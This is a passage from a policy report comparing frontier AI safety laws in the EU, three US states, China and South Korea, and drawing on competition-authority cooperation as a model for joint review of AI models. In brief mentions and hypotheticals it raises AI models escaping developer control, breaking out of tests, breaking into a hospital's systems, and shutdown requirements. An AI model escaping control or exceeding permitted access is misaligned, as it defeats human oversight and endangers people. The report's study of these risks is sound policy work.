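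This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the leading developers are American and already have a fairly lenient home state. Lancieri and colleagues think that US deregulation invites others to move there. The test would come if the United States adopted strict rules and another rich country did not. To relocate, a developer would need large data centres, chips, specialists and reliable courts in its new home. The banking results suggest that few countries would qualify, but those that did could attract a lot of business.

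Moving only the training would be easier than moving the headquarters, as the Chinese developers in Southeast Asia have shown, and harder for outsiders to notice. A new headquarters appears in company registers and in the news, but developers rarely publish where they train a model or who uses it before release. If a developer moved its riskiest tests to a country with lenient rules, authorities elsewhere might learn of it only after an accident.

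## How safety requirements differ and what the differences cost

Few developers move to escape a law, so most will have to follow several at once. From January 2027, an American developer that sells its models in Europe will have duties under the EU's AI Act and under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. South Korea and China have their own rules.

### The laws side by side

The AI Act states developers' duties in broad terms, and a separate code of practice spells out how to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code, and signing it is voluntary (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, while others must show it in some other way.

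The table compares the rules for the most powerful models. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps used to train a model, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, main duties from 2028 | In force since 2023, labelling rules since 2025 | In force since January 2026, no fines for at least a year |
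| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the AI Office | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Any generative AI service for the public | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus other criteria |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office | Public | Public | Public from 2028 | None | Internal risk management system |
| Risk assessment | Catastrophes and harm to society | Catastrophes | Catastrophes | Catastrophes | Mainly illegal content | Safety risks over the model's life |
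| Outside testing | Yes, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit from 2028 | Officials test the service before launch | Optional |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Within hours, under general cybersecurity rules | No fixed deadline |
| Model weights | Developer must secure them | Developer must describe how it secures them | Same as California | Same as California | No specific rule | No specific rule |
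| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by other laws; officials can suspend the service | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

China's rules are the hardest to compare with the others because they mostly concern the content a service provides to the public. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) describes them as advance control of content, with duties to moderate model output and label synthetic media. A government-backed framework also discusses loss of control over AI, but it is voluntary. South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer to the American laws, but it leaves much of the detail to decrees and guidelines, which *When AI Rules Diverge* describes as the Act's main weakness.

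### Which models the laws cover

The three American states define a frontier model in almost the same words. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The main duties apply only to developers with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The EU sets a computing threshold ten times lower and no minimum revenue, and the AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous.

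*Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May, three models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's strictest duties would therefore cover about eighteen models, while the American laws would cover only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The American number is probably too low, because Epoch can only estimate models about which enough is public, and the state laws also count computing power that developers use after the first training run.

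Developers who publish their models' weights still have these duties. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they are among the most powerful. Constantin (2026) pointed this out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* in September, when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it would publish the weights. The state laws make no exception for published weights.

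### Frameworks that developers write themselves

Each state law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework on its website. The laws list the same ten topics, including:

- how the developer decides that a model could cause a catastrophe
- what it does to reduce the danger
- how it protects unreleased weights
- how it manages risks when its own staff use a model

The developer must review the framework every year and explain any important change within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new model. It can black out trade secrets and security information if it says why.

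The states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but they can do little about a developer that writes a weak one. An early version of New York's bill would have banned the release of models that posed too high a risk, but legislators removed that rule. In the EU, the Act requires developers to reduce the risks they find, and the code requires signatories to send their frameworks to the AI Office. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where it helps to assess or reduce the risks. As a result, European officials see more of a developer's framework than American officials do, but the public may see less of it than in the US.

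The laws also differ on which risks a developer must assess. The state laws cover incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. They count only incidents in which the model helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The EU code adds dangers to society, such as large-scale manipulation, so a developer would have to consider whether its model could manipulate voters under the code but not under California's law.

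### Audits and outside tests

Legislators have disagreed most about whether outsiders should check a developer's work. California's legislators added mandatory outside checks to their bill in July 2025 but left them out of the final version. New York did much the same. Instead, developers in both states must disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

Illinois kept the requirement in the law its governor signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state to demand a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets the documents unredacted, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish the audit report, with any necessary redactions, within 30 days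 of receiving it.

An Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework and the law, while an evaluator under the EU code tests what the model can do. A developer that followed a weak framework could therefore pass the audit with a dangerous model, and one that ignored its own procedures could pass the evaluation if its model was safe.

The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Companies said that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that they should not "grade their own homework".

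### Incident deadlines and fines

Suppose that a developer learns on 1 March that its model has caused a death, and that the incident meets each law's definition. It has to report by 4 March in New York and Illinois, by 11 March under the EU code, and by 16 March in California. If people are still in danger, each state law also requires the developer to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. (CSIS gives Illinois's deadline as 15 days, but the bill says 72 hours.)

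California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can begin earlier, when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

The EU code sets its deadlines by the type of harm:

- two days if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted
- five days after a major breach of cybersecurity
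- ten days if someone dies
- fifteen days if the model harms people's health or rights, their property or the environment

These deadlines bind only developers that signed the code. The Act itself says that reports must come "without undue delay".

The EU gives developers more time than New York to report deaths, but its fines are far larger. For the developer in the earlier example, with a turnover of $60 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $1.8 billion, 600 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A $1 million fine would have little effect on a company of that size, so the state laws probably depend more on publicity.

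### Who signed the EU code

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed all three, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most powerful models. In July 2026, OpenAI described how its safety work matches the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

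xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta signed nothing. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. No Chinese developer is on the list.

Meta and the Chinese developers still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe. When the AI Office sent its first questions in August 2026, it expected every provider to have signed the code or found another way to comply with all three chapters, according to Mätzler. A company that refuses to sign avoids the code's detailed commitments but is less certain what the AI Office will accept.

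### Where the laws agree

CSIS compared six American state bills, the EU code's safety chapter, the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. It found four recurring measures: developers write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts blacked out), assess the risks of their models, and take steps to reduce those risks. Most of the nine sets of rules also require security against theft, protection for whistleblowers and reports of incidents.

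CSIS calls the four measures an emerging global baseline, but its comparison included neither China nor South Korea. It found that the measures differ in which models and risks they cover and who has duties. California and New York put duties only on developers, while Illinois also regulates auditors. The EU puts light duties on companies that fine-tune someone else's model.

The EU and the US influenced each other's rules, according to CSIS. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which also influenced the EU's negotiators. The same few companies lobbied everywhere, and many of the same people later worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Bengio supported SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, before he worked on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the expert report that shaped California's later law and was a vice chair of the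 code's transparency group.

The American bills also became weaker as they became more alike. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement that none of the later state bills includes. New York and Massachusetts moved towards California's wording once California had passed a law that companies could accept. CSIS describes the shared measures as a minimum everyone could agree on, and cites evidence that this minimum is low. The safety organisation SaferAI rated the risk management of companies that had published frameworks, and the highest score was 34%.

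### Duplicated work

Different rules can make a developer do the same work several times. Once all three state laws are fully in force, a large developer will have to send a summary of the risks from its own use of its models to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's Department of Financial Services and Illinois's emergency management agency. Summaries are normally due every three months, so the developer will usually make twelve submissions a year with much the same content. It must also register in New York and Illinois, pay a share of both offices' costs and, if it is a private company, name its larger shareholders in both states.

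The extra work is still fairly small. One framework can cover the ten topics, and one report on a new model can satisfy all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers will not run different models in different states.

The duties in all three laws apply in addition to any others. Each law would let a developer meet some or all of its duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if one ever exists. California and New York would allow this only for incident reports. Illinois would allow it for the whole law, but only if the federal rule also required independent audits.

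None of the three accepts compliance with the EU code as a substitute. A separate Illinois bill would treat a developer as having met one of its duties if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, but SB 315 has no such clause.

### Direct conflict

The safety laws in the table have no known direct conflicts, meaning cases where a developer cannot obey one law without breaking another. Almost all the laws add obligations, so a developer can usually comply with every law by following the strictest version of each rule. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline.

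Conflicts are more likely between a safety law and a rule about secrecy or national security. The closest case is the June 2026 American order against Fable and Mythos, which ended a month before the EU gained the power to demand access to models.

California's SB 53 gives way to federal law and to federal contracts that strictly conflict with it, and it lets developers redact information to comply with federal or state law. It has no equivalent clause for foreign law. If a European authority ordered a developer to keep secret something that SB 53 required it to publish, the developer would need another ground for redacting it, such as protecting a trade secret.

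### Gaps

California, New York and Illinois require developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. If spies quietly copied the weights of a leading American model, its developer would not have to tell any of the three states. But if it had signed the EU code and sold the model in Europe, it would have to tell the AI Office within five days. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which includes thefts that cause property damage or loss.

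The gap is more complete for smaller models. DeepSeek's R1 matched much larger models on many tasks but was probably trained with too little computing power to reach the American or EU threshold. An early version of New York's bill would have covered models trained on the answers of larger ones, as R1 partly was, but legislators dropped that clause. The EU's AI Office could still decide to cover such a model individually. Unless it does, no law in the table requires the developer to have a framework for preventing catastrophes, although anyone can download the weights.

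The UK government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models but had not done so by July 2025, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

### What a second opinion is worth

Völkerrechtsblog argues that divergent rules hurt medium-sized companies most, because large companies can pay for a compliance team in each jurisdiction while smaller ones have to leave some markets or accept legal risk. The article covers AI rules in general and gives no figures for these costs. Its argument is weaker for frontier models in the US, because the main duties in the American laws don't apply to developers with revenues below $500 million. It is stronger in the EU, where a small company with a large model has the same duties as Google.

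A second reviewer may offset some of these costs by noticing what the first one missed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $1 billion of harm. Suppose also that each reviewer misses such a flaw 20% of the time, independently of the other, and that the developer fixes any flaw that either finds.

| Reviews | Chance of missing the flaw | Expected harm | Gain from the last review |
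|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $10 million | |
| 1 | 20% | $2 million | $8 million |
| 2 | 4% | $400,000 | $1.6 million |
| 3 | 0.8% | $80,000 | $320,000 |
| 4 | 0.16% | $16,000 | $64,000 |

If a review costs $500,000, the second is worth paying for and the third is not. If the flaw would cause $10 billion of harm, every gain is ten times larger and even the fourth review is worth paying for. These numbers are invented, but in general each extra review adds less than the one before, and the number worth paying for depends on how bad the accident could be.

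The gain from repeated review disappears if the reviewers all run the same test and miss the same flaws. It also depends on someone examining the model again, which doesn't happen when a developer sends the same summary to three state offices. Most of the duplication under the American laws is this kind of repeated filing. The Illinois audit and the EU evaluation each add a new reviewer, and they examine different things, so a developer that pays for both is not paying twice for the same work.

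Differences between laws can also show which rules work. CSIS calls the states test beds, but so far their bills have mainly shown which rules can pass. Evidence about the rules' effects will come slowly. California must publish yearly summaries of incidents starting in January 2027, New York starting in 2028 and Illinois starting by 2029. Officials could then check whether reports that arrive after 72 hours contain anything useful or whether better information comes later.

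Audits will be harder to judge because Illinois will audit largely the same companies that California regulates without an audit, leaving no unaudited group for comparison.

### The bills in Congress

Federal law could end the differences between states. The Trump administration wants a light federal law that replaces state AI laws, and in March 2026 it sent Congress recommendations for one. Its earlier AI Action Plan also proposed limiting some federal funds for states with burdensome AI rules.

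In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. Its section on frontier models imposes the same main duties as the state laws, and CSIS reports that it would override state laws on AI development for three years.

By December the leading proposals had taken the opposite approach to state law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Congress has passed none of the three.

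If Congress overrode state laws for three years, developers would have fewer offices to report to, but Illinois's first audits, due in 2028, would probably not take place. A federal minimum would let states set stricter rules but could still remove some duplicate incident reporting, because California and New York are ready to accept equivalent federal rules. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept the federal rules only if the federal law also required independent audits.

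## How competition authorities cooperate and where cooperation stops

Competition authorities have for decades written agreements, now many in number, to reduce conflicts between their decisions. Nearly all of these leave each authority to apply its own law. The table lists the main ones, from least to most binding.

| Instrument | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| International Competition Network (2001) | Nothing binding. About 130 authorities write model practices that each may adopt |
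| US-EU merger best practices (2002, revised 2011) | Nothing binding. Officials try to align their timetables, analysis and remedies |
| OECD recommendation (2014) | Nothing binding. Governments should notify and consult each other and coordinate cases |
| Five-country framework (2020) | Nothing until countries sign agreements based on its model |
| US-EU agreement (1991) | Each side must notify the other, share what its law allows and consider the other's interests |
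| US-EU positive comity agreement (1998) | An authority normally suspends its own case if the other side is dealing with the problem properly |
| EU-Switzerland agreement (2013) | Authorities may exchange confidential evidence without the companies' consent |
| EU merger regulation (1989) | Member states must leave large mergers to the European Commission |

### The US-EU agreement of 1991

The US government and the European Commission signed their agreement on 23 September 1991. Under the text on the U.S. Department of Justice's website, each side has four main duties:

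- **Notification.** It must tell the other side when a case may affect the other's important interests, for example when it investigates a merger involving a company from there. It must do so early enough to take the other side's views into account.
- **Information.** Its officials must meet the other side's at least twice a year. It must also pass on significant evidence of conduct that the other side may want to pursue.
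- **Assistance.** It must help with the other side's cases as far as its laws, interests and resources allow.
- **Comity.** It must consider the other side's important interests when it decides whether to open a case, how far to take it and what remedy to demand.

The agreement also lists factors the authorities should weigh when interests clash: where most of the conduct took place, whether the companies meant to affect the enforcing side's market, and whether a decision would contradict the other side's laws. Learned Hand had made such intent a condition for applying US law in *Alcoa*, but in the agreement it is only one factor among several.

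Under the agreement, neither side has to share information if its own law forbids it or if sharing would harm its important interests. The most useful evidence in a competition case is often confidential, so much of it falls outside the duty to share. The agreement does not change existing law, and either side can end it with 60 days' notice.

France challenged the agreement within three months, arguing that the Commission could negotiate treaties but only the Council, where the member states' governments sit, could conclude them. The Commission replied that the agreement was merely an administrative arrangement, and that if the Commission failed to cooperate, the worst consequence would be the end of the agreement.

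The EU's highest court sided with France in *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (1994). The judges held that the agreement was binding, so the Community could be liable under international law for breaking it. The Commission's power to decide competition cases did not include the power to conclude treaties about them.

The judgment did little damage in practice. The European Commission (1994) proposed that the Council approve the agreement, arguing that this would not change the commitments. The Council and the Commission approved it in their *Decision of the Council and the Commission of 10 April 1995*, with effect from the original date in 1991. But the judgment showed that officials who can decide a case alone may still be unable to promise another country their cooperation.

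Outsiders can rarely tell whether comity has changed a decision. In their *OECD/ICN Report on International Co-operation in Competition Enforcement* (2021), the OECD and the International Competition Network (ICN) note that public examples are hard to find. One is the European Commission's decision in 1997 not to act on the military side of Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas.

### Asking the other side to act first

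Positive comity means that one authority asks another to investigate conduct on the other's territory, instead of pursuing it from abroad. The 1991 agreement already allowed such requests. The 1998 agreement, also on the U.S. Department of Justice's website, added rules on when the authority that makes the request should suspend its own case. It normally does so if all of these conditions hold:

- The conduct has no direct and substantial effect on its own consumers, or takes place mainly in the other side's territory and is aimed mainly at that territory.
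- The other side's law can deal with the harm adequately.
- The other authority agrees to commit enough resources, report on its progress, and try to obtain a remedy or start proceedings within six months.

An authority that decides not to wait must explain why, and one that does wait can reopen its case at any time. The agreement does not cover mergers.

The one well-known request came before these rules, in January 1997, when the US Justice Department asked the European Commission to investigate Lufthansa, Air France and Iberia. The three airlines owned Amadeus, the largest of the computer reservation systems that travel agents in Europe used to book flights. Its American competitor Sabre had complained that they gave it fares late, withheld some promotional fares and denied it certain ticketing functions. In *Justice Department Asks European Communities to Investigate Possible Anticompetitive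 Conduct* (1997), the department explained that the Commission was in the best position to investigate because the conduct had occurred in Europe and any harm fell mainly on consumers there.

In September 1999 Amadeus announced that the Commission had found no infringement by the company and intended to close that part of the case (Hospitality Net, *European Commission Rejects American Airlines / Sabre Complaint Against Amadeus*, 1999). In July 2000 the Commission closed its investigation of Air France after the airline agreed to offer Sabre terms equivalent to those it gave Amadeus (European Commission, 2000).

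Sabre therefore got much of what it wanted from Air France, and the United States did not have to sue a European airline. But the case took three and a half years, which suggests that the six-month target set in 1998 was very optimistic.

Few authorities have followed this example. Of those that answered the OECD and ICN's question about positive comity, 86% had never made such a request outside a regional network. Only three had, one of them just once, in the 1990s. A more basic limit is that the conduct must be illegal where it takes place. If Swiss law allowed the aluminium cartel in *Alcoa*, a request to Switzerland would have achieved nothing. Positive comity therefore cannot settle a disagreement about what the law should forbid, only who should act when both sides' laws forbid the conduct.

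Authorities defer to each other much more often without a formal request. About three quarters of those that answered consider foreign remedies when deciding their own cases. In 2014 Canada took no action on the German company Continental's purchase of Veyance, a maker of rubber products, because the remedies agreed in the United States also solved the Canadian problem. Mexico did the same when the chemical companies Dow and DuPont merged in 2017, relying on US and EU remedies.

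### Sharing confidential evidence

Two authorities can compare their analysis properly only if they can discuss the same documents, and most countries restrict what officials may share. A company can lift the restriction by signing a waiver. Merging companies often do, because they want a quick decision and remedies that don't contradict each other. A company accused of abusing its dominance has less reason to sign one, since it could help both authorities build a case against it.

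The US agencies and the Commission agreed on best practices for merger cases in 2002, the year after they disagreed over the proposed merger of GE and Honeywell. Under these practices, the authorities ask companies to grant waivers and coordinate the timing of their filings. Officials should compare their views at the main stages, interview witnesses together where useful, and look for compatible remedies. The 2011 revision puts more emphasis on the final stage, when the authorities choose remedies. Each authority keeps full discretion over its decision.

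Competition authorities can cooperate closely on a merger review. When the panel makers Louisiana-Pacific and Ainsworth planned to merge in 2014, Canadian and American officials attended each other's formal witness interviews, and their economists discussed data and statistical models together.

The EU-Switzerland agreement of 2013 goes further than the US-EU agreements. If both authorities are investigating the same or related conduct, either can give the other confidential evidence without the company's consent, but neither has to. They still need consent to share evidence that a company provided when it confessed to a cartel or settled a case. The five Nordic countries and a few other pairs of countries have comparable agreements. The United States has only one such agreement under its 1994 law on sharing antitrust evidence. It is with Australia, and the law excludes merger filings.

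In 2020 the competition authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US signed a framework with a model agreement attached. Countries that adopt the model could share confidential evidence and use their investigative powers for each other. The framework is not binding, so any two countries still have to sign an agreement, and may first have to change their laws.

In 2016 Norway's competition authority asked Denmark's for help with an investigation. The Danish authority could not search premises on Norway's behalf because Norway is outside the EU and the Nordic agreement then in force covered only notifications and the exchange of confidential information. Norway's authority had to ask the company in Denmark to provide information voluntarily. The Nordic countries signed a stronger agreement in 2017.

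Sharing everything could also make cartels harder to detect. Authorities discover many cartels because one member confesses in return for a lower fine or none. One authority told the OECD and ICN that companies may be reluctant to confess if their evidence could reach countries that would still fine them. The risk is greater when the receiving country can imprison managers.

### Recommendations and the International Competition Network

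In 2014 the OECD adopted a recommendation that asks governments to notify and consult each other about cases that affect them, and to coordinate when several investigate the same conduct. The recommendation also proposed work on model rules for sharing confidential information without consent. Between 2012 and the 2021 report, authorities and governments concluded about 45 new bilateral agreements. Only a handful allow confidential information to be shared without consent, and most of the rest promise little more than notification and regular contact.

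Competition authorities founded the International Competition Network (ICN) in October 2001, three months after the European Commission blocked GE's purchase of Honeywell. The ICN is not based on a treaty and cannot order its members to do anything. Its members write recommended practices, a model waiver for mergers, and lists of the officials to call in each country. The lists matter because more than a third of the authorities that answered the OECD and ICN's question on obstacles rated not knowing that another authority was involved as a highly important problem.

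### One authority for the whole EU

Within the EU, governments solved the problem by giving up some of their power. Since 1990 the Commission has decided on mergers above certain sales thresholds, and national authorities may not apply their own competition law to those deals, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. If each of the companies earns more than two thirds of its EU sales in the same member state, that state reviews the merger instead. Companies cannot choose or avoid the Commission by moving their headquarters, because jurisdiction depends on sales.

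In the earlier merger example, each authority wrongly blocks 10% of harmless mergers and wrongly clears 20% of harmful ones, though these rates are invented. If all 27 member states reviewed a harmless merger independently, it would fail 94% of the time, compared with 10% if the Commission reviewed it alone. But the Commission alone would let 20% of harmful mergers through, while 27 independent reviewers would let through almost none.

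National authorities advise the Commission in contested cases, but they cannot overrule it. In 2019 the Commission blocked a merger of Siemens's and Alstom's train businesses that the French and German governments supported.

The Commission can take a government to court for refusing to accept its merger decisions. In 2006 it approved a bid by the German energy company E.ON for its Spanish competitor Endesa, and Spain's energy regulator then attached its own conditions. The Commission ordered Spain to withdraw them, and the Court of Justice ruled against Spain in 2008. The ruling upheld the Commission's authority, but E.ON had abandoned its bid the year before.

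The United States and the EU have no comparable arrangement. They share no merger law and no court that both would obey, and neither has offered to let the other decide.

### The attempt at the World Trade Organization

Governments have also tried to agree on worldwide competition rules. The 1948 charter for an International Trade Organization had a chapter on restrictive business practices, but the US Congress never approved the charter. In 1996 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) set up a working group on trade and competition. The EU wanted a binding agreement under which every member would ban serious cartels, treat foreign and domestic companies alike, follow fair procedures and cooperate with the others.

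Many developing countries objected to the proposed WTO rules on competition. Some had no competition authority and doubted they could afford one, and some feared that rich countries would use the rules to force open their markets. American officials worried that governments would settle for weak common rules and that trade panels would second-guess decisions to prosecute. Talks at the WTO's 2003 ministerial conference in Cancún broke down over a group of proposed subjects that included competition, and members dropped competition from the negotiations in 2004.

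The EU's proposal would not have prevented a dispute like GE/Honeywell. It focused on cartels and basic principles, and the EU did not want WTO panels to review decisions in individual cases.

### How often authorities cooperate

The best figures on cooperation come from the 2019 survey for the OECD and ICN's report. The survey covers 62 authorities, just under half of the ICN's members, from economies that account for about 80% of world output. Authorities that rarely cooperate may have been less likely to answer. Most questions leave out regional networks, so the results understate cooperation within Europe.

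Between 2007 and 2012, 31% of the authorities that answered had not cooperated in any case. In the newer survey, which covers years up to 2018, the figure was 9%. The share that had cooperated in more than five cases changed little, so much of the growth in cooperation came from authorities that now cooperate occasionally.

The type of case matters more. The table shows the share of authorities that use each form of cooperation in at least a fifth of the cases where it would be feasible. Abuse cases are brought against a single powerful company, like the ones against Microsoft and Google.

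| Form of cooperation | Mergers | Cartels | Abuse cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the status of an investigation | 51% | 45% | 29% |
| Sharing theories of how the conduct does harm | 48% | 32% | 30% |
| Sharing business information with a waiver | 35% | 33% | 7% |
| Coordinating the timing of decisions | 24% | 30% | 11% |
| Coordinating penalties or remedies | 29% | 12% | 7% |
| Sharing confidential business information without a waiver | 3% | 2% | 2% |

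Cooperation is weakest in abuse cases, where outsiders also know least about how often authorities disagree. It also tends to start late. About 30% of authorities frequently cooperate during an investigation, but only 4% do so before opening one.

Authorities mention legal limits most often as an obstacle to cooperation. Of those that answered, 61% rated legal limits highly important, compared with 45% for missing waivers, 39% for other authorities' unwillingness to cooperate, and 38% for a lack of staff or time. Only 22% rated differences in legal standards highly important, and 3% said the same of time zones.

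The OECD and ICN asked what limits cooperation, so the low figure for legal standards does not show that differing standards rarely lead to conflicting decisions. Two authorities with different standards can exchange documents without difficulty and still reach opposite decisions.

### Whether cooperation prevents conflict

US and EU authorities reached conflicting decisions on the GE/Honeywell merger even though they had cooperated closely under an agreement that was already ten years old. Sharing evidence did not settle their disagreement about what makes a merger harmful. The agreement required each side to consider the other's interests, but only as far as its own law allowed.

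Defenders of cooperation can reply that there has been no similar transatlantic merger dispute since. Bergman and colleagues found that EU and US merger decisions became more alike after 2004. Some large later cases also went smoothly. At least eight jurisdictions attached conditions to the Dow/DuPont merger, and their authorities worked together to make the remedies compatible.

It is hard to know how much of this convergence came from cooperation. The Commission's court defeats in 2002 and the EU's new legal test and guidelines in 2004 would have brought European decisions closer to American ones even if the officials had never met. But they had been meeting regularly, and the new EU guidelines resemble the American ones. These meetings may have slowly changed how each side thought about mergers while doing little to settle the cases under review.

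The UK provides a cleaner test, because it left the one-stop shop at the end of 2020 with a merger test very close to the EU's. Within three years the two had disagreed on at least three large deals:

- In 2022 the EU accepted remedies for a merger of the crane makers Cargotec and Konecranes, and the UK blocked it.
- In 2023 they split over Microsoft's original offer for Activision.
- Later that year the EU blocked the travel company Booking's purchase of the flight seller eTraveli, which the UK had approved.

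These are only a few of the deals that both authorities have reviewed, but the two could not have disagreed in this way while one of them decided for both. The EU and the UK finished negotiating their own cooperation agreement in October 2024, though it might not have changed these outcomes had it existed earlier. In the crane and Activision cases, the authorities mostly agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether the companies' promises would remove it. More evidence does not necessarily settle that kind of disagreement.

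Authorities that agree can still end up with opposite results, because no cooperation agreement binds the judges who may have the final say. British and American officials worked closely on Sabre's purchase of Farelogix, which supplied booking software to airlines, and both opposed it. In April 2020 a US judge refused to block the deal, and two days later the UK authority prohibited it. The companies then abandoned the deal.

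### The 2024 joint statement on AI

The main attempt to apply this kind of cooperation to AI is the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, published on 23 July 2024 by the European Commission, the UK's CMA, the US Justice Department and the FTC. According to a law firm's note on JD Supra, the US and EU authorities had held regular talks on technology markets since 2021, most recently in April 2024.

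The four authorities agreed on three risks. A few companies could control the chips, computing power, data and specialists that developers need. Large technology companies could use AI to extend the power they already have. They could also use investments and partnerships to neutralise possible competitors. The authorities' principles for avoiding these risks are fair dealing, products that work together, and real choice for customers and for people who sell content to AI companies.

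The joint statement creates no duties, and the authorities wrote in it that their decisions "will always remain sovereign and independent". They promised, where appropriate, to share their understanding of the issues and to use their own powers. The CMA (2024) added that signing did not change how it would review AI partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. Its later decisions on those partnerships depended on British rules about influence and sales.

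It is doubtful that the statement still guides the four authorities. Three of the four officials who signed it had left office by the end of January 2025: Margrethe Vestager in Brussels, and Jonathan Kanter and Lina Khan in Washington. Some of their concerns remain. Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, also sees the main danger in chips and other inputs, and the Justice Department's questions about Nvidia and Hugging Face fit the statement well. But any competition authority would probably ask those questions, so they are weak evidence that anyone still consults the statement.

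In the statement, the four authorities promised to be sceptical of companies that cite privacy or security as grounds for refusing to make their products work with others. They also did not discuss whether competing developers may agree on safety tests or on a slower pace of development, the question that divided officials two years later, and they do not appear to have taken a joint position on it since.

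## Proposals for joint review of frontier models

The antitrust agreements leave each authority free to reach its own decision. Governments could copy them for AI, or go further by testing models together, accepting each other's tests, letting one authority decide for several countries, or creating an international body. The table starts with the design that requires the least of governments.

| | The developer submits | Who decides | A country that disagrees can | Problem it would reduce |
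|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Incident reports and its own test results | Each country | Decide as before | Authorities learn too late about a danger that another one knows |
| Joint testing | Early access to the model | Each country | Refuse the model at home | Most governments cannot examine a model before release |
| Recognising tests | One application, to one country | That country, for the others | Stop recognising its tests | Duplicated tests and paperwork |
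| Lead authority | One application, to the lead | The lead, for everyone | Object before the decision, or go to court | Contradictory orders |
| International body | Whatever its own country requires | The body certifies countries, which license developers | Leave, and lose trade | Dangerous releases from the most permissive country |

Governments have begun to share information and to test models together. For AI, the other three designs exist only as proposals.

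### Sharing information

The widest exchange so far, the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, covers AI in general rather than particular models. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on it. The listed nominating bodies include China, India and the EU, but not the United States. Governments can therefore argue from a common account of the risks. But the report summarises existing research, so a regulator can't learn from it why a particular model broke out of a test last month.

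The EU's AI Office can demand that kind of information. The AI Act lets the Commission pass confidential material to foreign regulators with which it has a confidentiality agreement. A developer could also consent to the exchange, as merging companies do when they sign waivers, though it would have less reason to after an accident than before a launch.

Under the international convention on civil aviation, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the plane have a right to send representatives. If the same rule applied to AI and an American model broke into a French hospital's systems during a test, France would lead the investigation and the United States could send representatives. At present, the French authorities would have to ask the developer for information.

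Governments took a small step towards such an exchange in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026. According to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers promise to work on common definitions of serious incidents and on rapid alerts, and to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose the known risks of their models, to be able to shut a model down even during training or internal use, and to support outside evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers agreed only to explore whether a permanent mechanism for handling incidents would help.

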